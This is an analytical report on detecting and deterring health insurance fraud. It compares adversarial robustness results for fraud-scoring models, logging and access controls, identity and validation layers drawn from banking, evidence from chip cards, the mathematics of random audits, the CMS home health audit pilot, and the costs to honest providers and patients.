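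| Data | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, input checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, anonymized | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training helped on three of the four datasets, and input checking helped on none. The largest gain was on the loan dataset, where 20 percent of loans ended in default, so a random ordering would score about 0.20. The attack pushed the undefended network's score below that. Adversarial training brought it back to roughly its level before the attack, which was not very high.

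These results probably overstate the protection. Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of attack for training and testing, but a real attacker could choose a different one. NIST cites researchers who broke 13 published defenses with attacks designed for those defenses. The comparison also does not show how much accuracy the network lost on ordinary records, and none of the datasets contains insurance claims.

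Limiting the attacker to fields a fraudster might control weakened the attack on online payments but not on loans, a result that may be more useful to insurers. On payments, the attack cut the undefended network's score from 0.433 to 0.079 when the attacker could change any field, but only to 0.412 under that limit. The limit made no difference on loans because borrowers could change information that the network relied on. A fraud-scoring model that relies heavily on the provider's own diagnosis codes has the same weakness as the loan model. One that relies on pharmacy records and other doctors' claims would be harder for a single provider to influence.

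Adversarial training has another drawback for claims review. It teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, but the honest clinic's new diagnosis was a slight change that should have altered the answer. A model trained this way might stop the dishonest clinic's claim, but it would stop the honest one too. Certified defenses, which mathematically guarantee that small changes will not alter the output, have the same drawback. They also scale poorly to tables with many different kinds of fields, according to *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025).

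Amerirad and colleagues think insurers should begin with sensitivity audits, which the European Commission has promoted for models used in public policy. For example, an insurer could take 1,000 paid claims, change one entry in each and count how many its model would then refuse. If a single diagnosis code decided most payments for a service, the insurer could start asking for medical records for that service. Amerirad and colleagues consider a defense worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss, which is the damage from each attack multiplied by how often attacks happen. They did not run such an audit on claims. An audit's results would show which fields are most useful to falsify, so an insurer would need to restrict who could read them.

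An audit's result can depend on how the auditor alters the records. In one version of the loan test, Zeng and colleagues let the attack make any change and discarded invalid records afterward, which left an average of about 4 successful alterations. When the attack kept every record valid from the start and changed only fields that borrowers control, it produced about 2,832. An insurer that used the first method could wrongly conclude that its model was safe. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) introduces AURORA, an open-source testing tool that penalizes implausible alterations.

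State regulators could ask insurers for such test results. Texas and California already have rules for inspecting or assessing insurers' AI tools, but these rules do not cover hospitals that buy denial-prediction models.

### Large billers, insiders and small practices

A large biller can avoid most access controls by training its own surrogate model. *Deep Claim* needed only providers' claims and the payers' replies, which served as labels, and did not have to query any payer's model. A hospital system could do the same on its own computers, where no vendor would limit or log its queries. NIST describes a similar case outside insurance, in which researchers trained a copy of a commercial email filter and used what they learned to get past the original.

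Insiders at a payer may have access to its models through their work. Limiting access by role could prevent a claims clerk from running unlimited tests, and a log of staff queries might expose someone who repeatedly scored a provider's claims before the provider filed them. The people who maintain the log would still be a risk. For example, one vendor of medical-record software told HHS OIG that any programmer could delete its log.

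Tight limits would burden small practices most, because they have too few claims to train a good model of their own. Suppose a practice files 5,000 claims a year and changes a code on 500 of them. At three minutes each, justifying those changes would take 25 hours a year, and justifying every claim would take 250. Doctors already spend a lot of time on insurers' checks. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey cited by Amador Medina and colleagues, physicians averaged 40 prior-authorization requests a week, which took about 13 hours of physician and staff time.

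To reduce the burden, Amador Medina and colleagues suggest exempting providers with consistently low risk from extra checks. They base the idea on a Texas "gold card" law that excuses doctors from prior authorization if insurers have consistently approved their requests. This would help honest practices, but a biller who tunes false claims to pass review could also build a clean record. The exemption would be safer if exempt providers still faced random audits.

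### Whether these measures reduce fraud

None of this research measured whether fraud fell after a provider or payer adopted one of these safeguards. The closest real-world evidence is the hospital survey, which counted safeguards but did not compare billing at hospitals with and without them.

Experience outside health care suggests that defenses against sophisticated attacks may not be the most urgent. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites (fake sites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector could not classify confidently, researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping and blurring images, rather than mathematical optimization. Defendants in the known health fraud cases used similarly crude methods, faking notes and recordings. A reliable log would do more against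 such fraud than adversarial training.

A vendor could test record links and logs by giving them to a random half of its customers. Auditors who did not know which customers had them would compare samples of changed codes with the medical records. They would also need to count missed corrections, because clerks might stop using a tedious tool, which would reduce correct changes as well as false ones. Even a good result might not apply to providers intent on fraud, who could choose a vendor without these controls.

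## Checking that the billed care took place

Logs and access limits do little against a provider that writes a false record from the start. A payer can make this kind of fraud harder by checking evidence the provider doesn't control. If a clinic bills for a knee scan, the payer can ask the patient whether it happened, request the dated image file, or call the doctor who ordered it. A denial-prediction model can help the clinic choose a diagnosis the payer will accept, but the patient can still report that no scan took place.

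Each additional source of evidence that an insurer checks makes a false claim harder to support. Changing a billing code takes seconds, but supporting 500 claims for scans that never happened would require 500 patients willing to confirm them, or 500 forged image files, each consistent with that patient's earlier scans. Anyone who joins the scheme also wants to be paid and may later testify.

Some fraudsters pay for help from patients or doctors. GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026) describes patients who took kickbacks and a Texas doctor who signed thousands of false orders and medical records for braces and genetic tests. If a payer had called this doctor to check, the doctor would probably have said that every order was genuine.

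Proof that a visit took place also doesn't show that the patient needed it. GAO cites an Arizona couple who received more than $600 million from Medicare and other payers for unnecessary skin substitutes, some applied to wounds that had already healed. The patients could truthfully have confirmed receiving them. Checking that care took place is therefore most useful for catching bills for care never given. To catch upcoding, a payer also needs independent evidence of the patient's condition.

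### The three-layer proposal

Amador Medina and colleagues propose that health insurers adopt three kinds of protection used in banking. An identity layer would keep impostors out, a validation layer would check every claim before payment, and a scoring layer would look for suspicious patterns in real time.

In the identity layer, software would check each provider's license with the state medical board and search government exclusion lists, both at enrollment and afterward. Someone would confirm that the practice exists at its stated address. Providers would submit claims with a digital certificate or a second proof of identity, so a stolen provider number would not be enough to bill. Patients could identify themselves with a digital wallet or an insurance card linked to a biometric, such as a fingerprint.

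Medicare already visits high-risk suppliers and fingerprints their owners for criminal background checks. In 2023 it made more than 7,000 unannounced visits to confirm the addresses of all enrolled hospices. Fraudsters have responded by recruiting front owners with clean records or buying companies that are already enrolled. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. According to prosecutors, the people behind the scheme had bought existing suppliers. New owners must report such a purchase, but one of Medicare's fraud contractors told GAO that they do not always do so.

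For the validation layer, payers would put contracts and fee schedules into machine-readable form. Software could then deny a second claim for a procedure that the contract covers only once a year. It would also check whether a claim is clinically plausible, for example whether the facility has the license and equipment for the surgery it billed. These checks would catch careless fraud, but most test whether the claim is consistent with other data, not whether the care happened. Some would also flag honest claims. One proposed warning sign is an office visit on the same day as a hospital admission, but a doctor may see a very sick patient in the morning and send them to the hospital that afternoon.

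Amador Medina and colleagues describe this approach as "never trust, always verify". But in their design, only claims above a chosen risk score would get closer scrutiny, and payers would process the rest at least as fast as they do now. A biller could therefore avoid the extra checks by lowering a false claim's score. The proposal also asks insurers to tell providers in their networks their criteria for flagging claims, which would make the score easier to lower.

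The scoring layer would combine each payer's models with warnings from other payers, shared as threats emerged instead of in periodic reports. It would build on the Healthcare Fraud Prevention Partnership, which had more than 300 member organizations in 2023. The catheter case supports this part of the proposal. CMS says it suspended payments in time to stop more than 99 percent of the money from being paid, but it did not tell the private insurers that cover patients' share of Medicare bills. Representatives of these insurers estimated that the companies may have paid tens of millions of dollars. CMS began sending the insurers a list of suspended providers in December 2025.

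The paper reports no trial of the three layers together. It lists ways to measure success, including the rate of false alarms and the fraud prevented per dollar spent, and recommends that independent auditors check the results. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for the proposal rests largely on banks' experience, most clearly with chip cards.

### What chip cards did to fraud

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be reused. From October 2015, US card networks made most merchants liable for in-person fraud if a customer had a chip card and the merchant had no terminal to read it.

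Visa (2018) reported that counterfeit fraud at US merchants that had completed the chip upgrade fell 76 percent between the last quarter of 2015 and the last quarter of 2017. Visa (2019) reported a fall of 80 percent for upgraded merchants by September 2018, but only 48 percent for all merchants. Thieves could still use counterfeit cards at terminals that read the magnetic stripe.

The results over a longer period are less impressive. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) calculated debit card fraud rates from Federal Reserve data. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, where Hayashi works, published an update in 2026. The table gives fraud in cents per $100 of in-person spending.

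| Type of fraud | Card network | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit card | Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen card | Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen card | Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

On the Visa-type networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents by 2017 and then rose. Hayashi suggests that criminals copied stripes and made cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that even a modern terminal would fall back on the stripe. Most purchases on these networks also required no PIN, which made stolen cards easy to use. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate was only about 0.1 cents in 2021.

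Amador Medina and colleagues acknowledge that chips pushed fraud toward purchases made without the card, such as online orders. In many countries this happened soon after the switch to chips, but a separate Kansas City Fed briefing found no immediate surge in the United States, where the rate of such fraud had been rising before 2015 and continued to rise gradually. Criminals there may have had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy.

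### Where health care fraud would move

If insurers gave every patient a chip card to tap at each visit, a sham clinic with a stolen patient list could no longer bill for office visits, because it would not have the cards. It could bill instead for telehealth, home care or mailed supplies, unless insurers found another way to confirm those services. Medicare's fraud contractors told GAO that schemes already move to other services or parts of the country once investigators discover them.

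The system would also need a fallback for patients who arrive unconscious or without a card. Amador Medina and colleagues want to preserve simple non-digital ways to prove identity, since older and poorer adults are less likely to have a smartphone or broadband. A fraudster could exploit the fallback by reporting that every patient had forgotten the card. The payer could scrutinize providers that report many exceptions, but an honest clinic for homeless patients might report more of them than a fraudulent clinic.

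A tap would show that the card was at the clinic, but not what the doctor did there. A provider could still bill a short visit at the highest level, or pay patients to come in for care they did not need. Fraud might shift from invented visits to upcoded or unnecessary ones. That could be an improvement, because a clinic can see only so many patients in a day, while a list of stolen names can support thousands of claims.

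Payers would have trouble telling whether this shift had happened. Sparrow points out that credit card holders usually notice a false charge because they are asked to pay it, so banks know roughly how much of this fraud occurs. An insured patient may pay little or nothing toward a false medical claim and never learn of it. If a payer detected less fraud after introducing the cards, fraudsters might have stopped or found something the payer was not checking.

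Payers decide how much to spend on fraud control based on how much fraud they find, so those that spend little find little, which seems to justify the low spending. Sparrow calls this a circular trap and proposes thoroughly auditing a random sample of claims to estimate how much fraud there is in all of them.

### Why chance is hard to evade

In the simplest random audit, every claim has the same chance of a thorough check, whatever its score. A biller can't reduce that chance by choosing a safer diagnosis or imitating ordinary billing, and can face fewer audits only by sending fewer false claims.

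If a payer audits 1 percent of claims at random, the chance that it will draw at least one of n false claims is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a payer audits a random 1 percent of claims, the chance that it draws at least one of a biller's 500 false claims is 99.3 percent, and on average it would draw five. The auditor must still recognize a drawn claim as false. If the auditor recognizes a share r of the false claims drawn, the chance of discovering at least one of n false claims is 1 − (1 − 0.01r)ⁿ.

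| False claims sent | Auditor recognizes all | Auditor recognizes half | Auditor recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 39% |

If the auditor only read the paperwork, a biller with convincing forged records might face odds close to those in the last column, or better. The table also shows that random audits pose little threat to someone who sends only a few false claims.

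A payer can also use random audits to estimate how much fraud its other controls miss. Suppose a fraud-scoring model passes 100,000 claims as low-risk, and auditors check 1,000 of them at random and find 20 false. The payer can estimate that 2 percent of the low-risk claims, or 2,000, are false, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. An audit of only high-scoring claims could not provide this estimate. The estimate would be too low if the auditors missed some of the false claims in their sample.

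### Checking truth as well as paperwork

Medicare audits about 37,500 randomly selected claims a year, but its reviewers rely mainly on records from providers. In 2009 Senate testimony, Sparrow called for an audit that would confirm with the patient or someone else that the diagnosis was genuine and the treatment took place. The audit would also search the provider's other claims for suspicious patterns, such as referrals among companies with the same owners.

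CMS later designed a fraud audit much like this for home health care. Its *Supporting Statement*, written in 2016 to seek approval for the interviews, describes a sample of 2,000 claims. Trained interviewers would visit both the patient and the agency without warning, to leave less time for forging records or coaching the patient. They would note whether the patient seemed to need care at home, and whether the agency had a plausible number of staff or showed signs of copied documents.

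The interviewers would also question the doctor who had referred the patient. They would do half of these interviews in person and half by phone, to see whether the extra travel was worthwhile. The interviews would be by appointment, which would give a dishonest doctor time to prepare. A panel of experienced investigators would then review all the evidence and label a claim "probable fraud" if the evidence justified referring the provider to law enforcement. The panel would call the fraud only "probable" because a court would have to decide whether the provider had intended to defraud.

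Part B of CMS's *Supporting Statement* describes a basic sampling plan in which CMS would choose agencies at random and then choose one claim from each. An agency with 10,000 claims would be no more likely to be visited than one with 100, but its result would count 100 times as much in the national estimate of false claims. This plan spreads the burden across agencies but is less useful as a deterrent, because sending more false claims would not raise an agency's chance of a visit.

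CMS does not appear to have published an estimate from the pilot. It expected to spend $3.6 million to $5.5 million on collecting the data, or about $1,800 to $2,750 per claim. At that price, checking 37,500 claims would cost about $68 million to $103 million a year. Auditing 1 percent of the 1.1 billion claims that Medicare's contractors handle would be far too expensive, at $20 billion to $30 billion.

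The smaller audit would be affordable and could measure fraud well, but it would do little to deter an individual biller. If every claim were equally likely to be audited, someone with 500 false claims would have less than a 2 percent chance of having one selected. A payer could visit a small sample and contact a much larger one by phone or mail. The phone and mail checks would be cheaper but miss more fraud, and the payer could use the visits to estimate roughly how much more.

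Sparrow thought Medicare and Medicaid should spend 1 or 2 percent of their budgets on checking payments, up from about 0.1 percent in 2009. The inspector general was then reporting savings of about $17 for every dollar spent, which Sparrow took as a sign that the programs were spending too little. But $17 was an average, and investigators had presumably pursued the easiest cases first, so the next dollar might have saved much less. A good measurement of fraud would help determine how much more to spend.

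Insurers had told Sparrow that random audits were unfair to doctors and took investigators away from known suspects. Home health companies similarly objected to the pilot, saying CMS should pursue the fraudulent agencies it could already identify from claims. CMS replied that there had never been a valid estimate of the fraud rate. Auditing known suspects does recover money faster, since a random sample consists mostly of honest claims, but it cannot reveal a type of fraud that nobody suspects yet.

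### Authenticating images and records

Payers can also ask for evidence that is harder to alter. Finlayson and colleagues suggest calculating a hash, a short code, from a medical image when the camera or scanner records it, and storing the hash securely. The payer would later hash the image it received and compare the two codes. They would differ if a dermatologist had changed even one pixel to fool a neural network. This check would expose the invisible alterations that defeated the medical image classifiers, without requiring a better classifier.

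The hash would not reveal whether the original picture was fraudulent when taken. A dermatologist could photograph another patient's melanoma or a synthetic image on a screen, and the hashes would still match. To prevent this, the system would need to link the image to the patient and the visit, and might need a second view or an examination by another doctor. Harmless changes, such as compressing a large file, would also alter the hash, so the provider would have to keep the original. Hospitals and insurers would need compatible equipment and secure storage for the hashes.

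Motor insurers face a similar problem with photographs of damage. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, adapted a model to classify car damage from images. They also warn that fraudsters can use generative AI to fabricate images and documents for insurance claims. Classifying damage more accurately would not show whether a photographed dent existed. An insurer can still inspect the car or ask the repair shop, but a rash photographed for a health claim may have healed before anyone checks.

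A stored hash, like a log, could date a written note but not prove it true. A payer would learn more from a pharmacy's record that the patient collected a drug, or from a breathing machine's log of the hours it ran. These records can also be wrong, for example if a patient leaves the machine running unused, but a provider would find it difficult to forge them for hundreds of people.

### Delay, privacy and false accusations

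Prompt-payment laws, such as Medicare's 30-day limit for clean claims, restrict how long a payer can spend checking a claim. CMS officials also say they have no authority to deny a single claim based only on data analytics. An audit after payment avoids the deadline but leaves the payer to recover the money, which is difficult in what investigators call a "bust-out" scheme, where a fraudster quickly bills huge sums and disappears.

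CMS can suspend payments to a provider while it investigates, as it did with the catheter suppliers. It estimates that its actions against suspected fraud prevented $11.9 billion in Medicare payments from fiscal year 2022 through 2024. About $8 billion of that came from revoking or deactivating providers' billing privileges, and only $27 million from manually reviewing claims before payment. The $8 billion is a projection of payments avoided, so the two amounts are not directly comparable. Even so, action against a provider can stop thousands of false claims at once.

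Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are false, and a check catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the honest claims. It would flag 900 false claims and 1,980 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged claims would be honest. A wrongful suspension could leave an honest practice unable to pay its staff, so a flag should lead to a quick request for evidence, not an accusation.

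Patients can also be mistaken. Someone with dementia may forget a nurse's visit, and another patient may not recognize the name of the laboratory that tested their blood. In the CMS pilot, interviewers could speak to a relative or caregiver if the patient could not answer. An auditor should compare several patients' accounts before concluding that a provider lied.

To protect patients from delays, Amador Medina and colleagues want a person to review any fraud decision that affects access to care before it takes effect. Patients would not have to pay while the insurer and provider argued. Checking most claims after the visit would also help, because the patient would already have received the care.

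Linking identity, medical and financial records creates a privacy risk even if it reduces fraud. Congress ordered a national health identifier in 1996 but has blocked funding for it since 1999 because of privacy objections. A payer could limit the risk by asking a pharmacy only whether a patient collected a particular drug, without requesting the full prescription history. Even that question can reveal something sensitive, and an unexpected call about a psychiatric visit could reveal the visit to the patient's family.

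### Exempting trusted providers

Amador Medina and colleagues suggest exempting reliable providers from extra checks, which would reduce many of these burdens. But a record of approvals is weak evidence against fraud, because insurers can approve a provider's requests without auditors confirming that the care took place.

Fraudsters can also use a published exemption to work out which companies are worth buying. Someone could buy a small supplier with a clean record and use its exemption to bill for equipment that nobody receives. The payer could end the exemption when ownership changed, but the buyer might conceal the sale, so the payer would also need to watch for a new bank account, a new type of service or a sudden rise in billing.

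Random audits would be a better basis for trust than past approvals, though they would take time. If a practice files 5,000 claims a year and the payer audits 1 percent, auditors will check about 50. Even if all 50 are genuine, as many as 6 percent of the practice's claims could plausibly be false. Several years of clean audits would be more convincing, if the same people still ran the practice.

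Exempt providers should remain in the random sample, perhaps at a lower rate. If the payer audited 0.2 percent of their claims, an honest practice with 5,000 claims a year would face about 10 checks. A fraudster who bought the practice and sent 500 false claims would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one being audited. Removing exempt providers from the sample would also make the payer's estimate of fraud too low, because it would leave out any false claims they sent.
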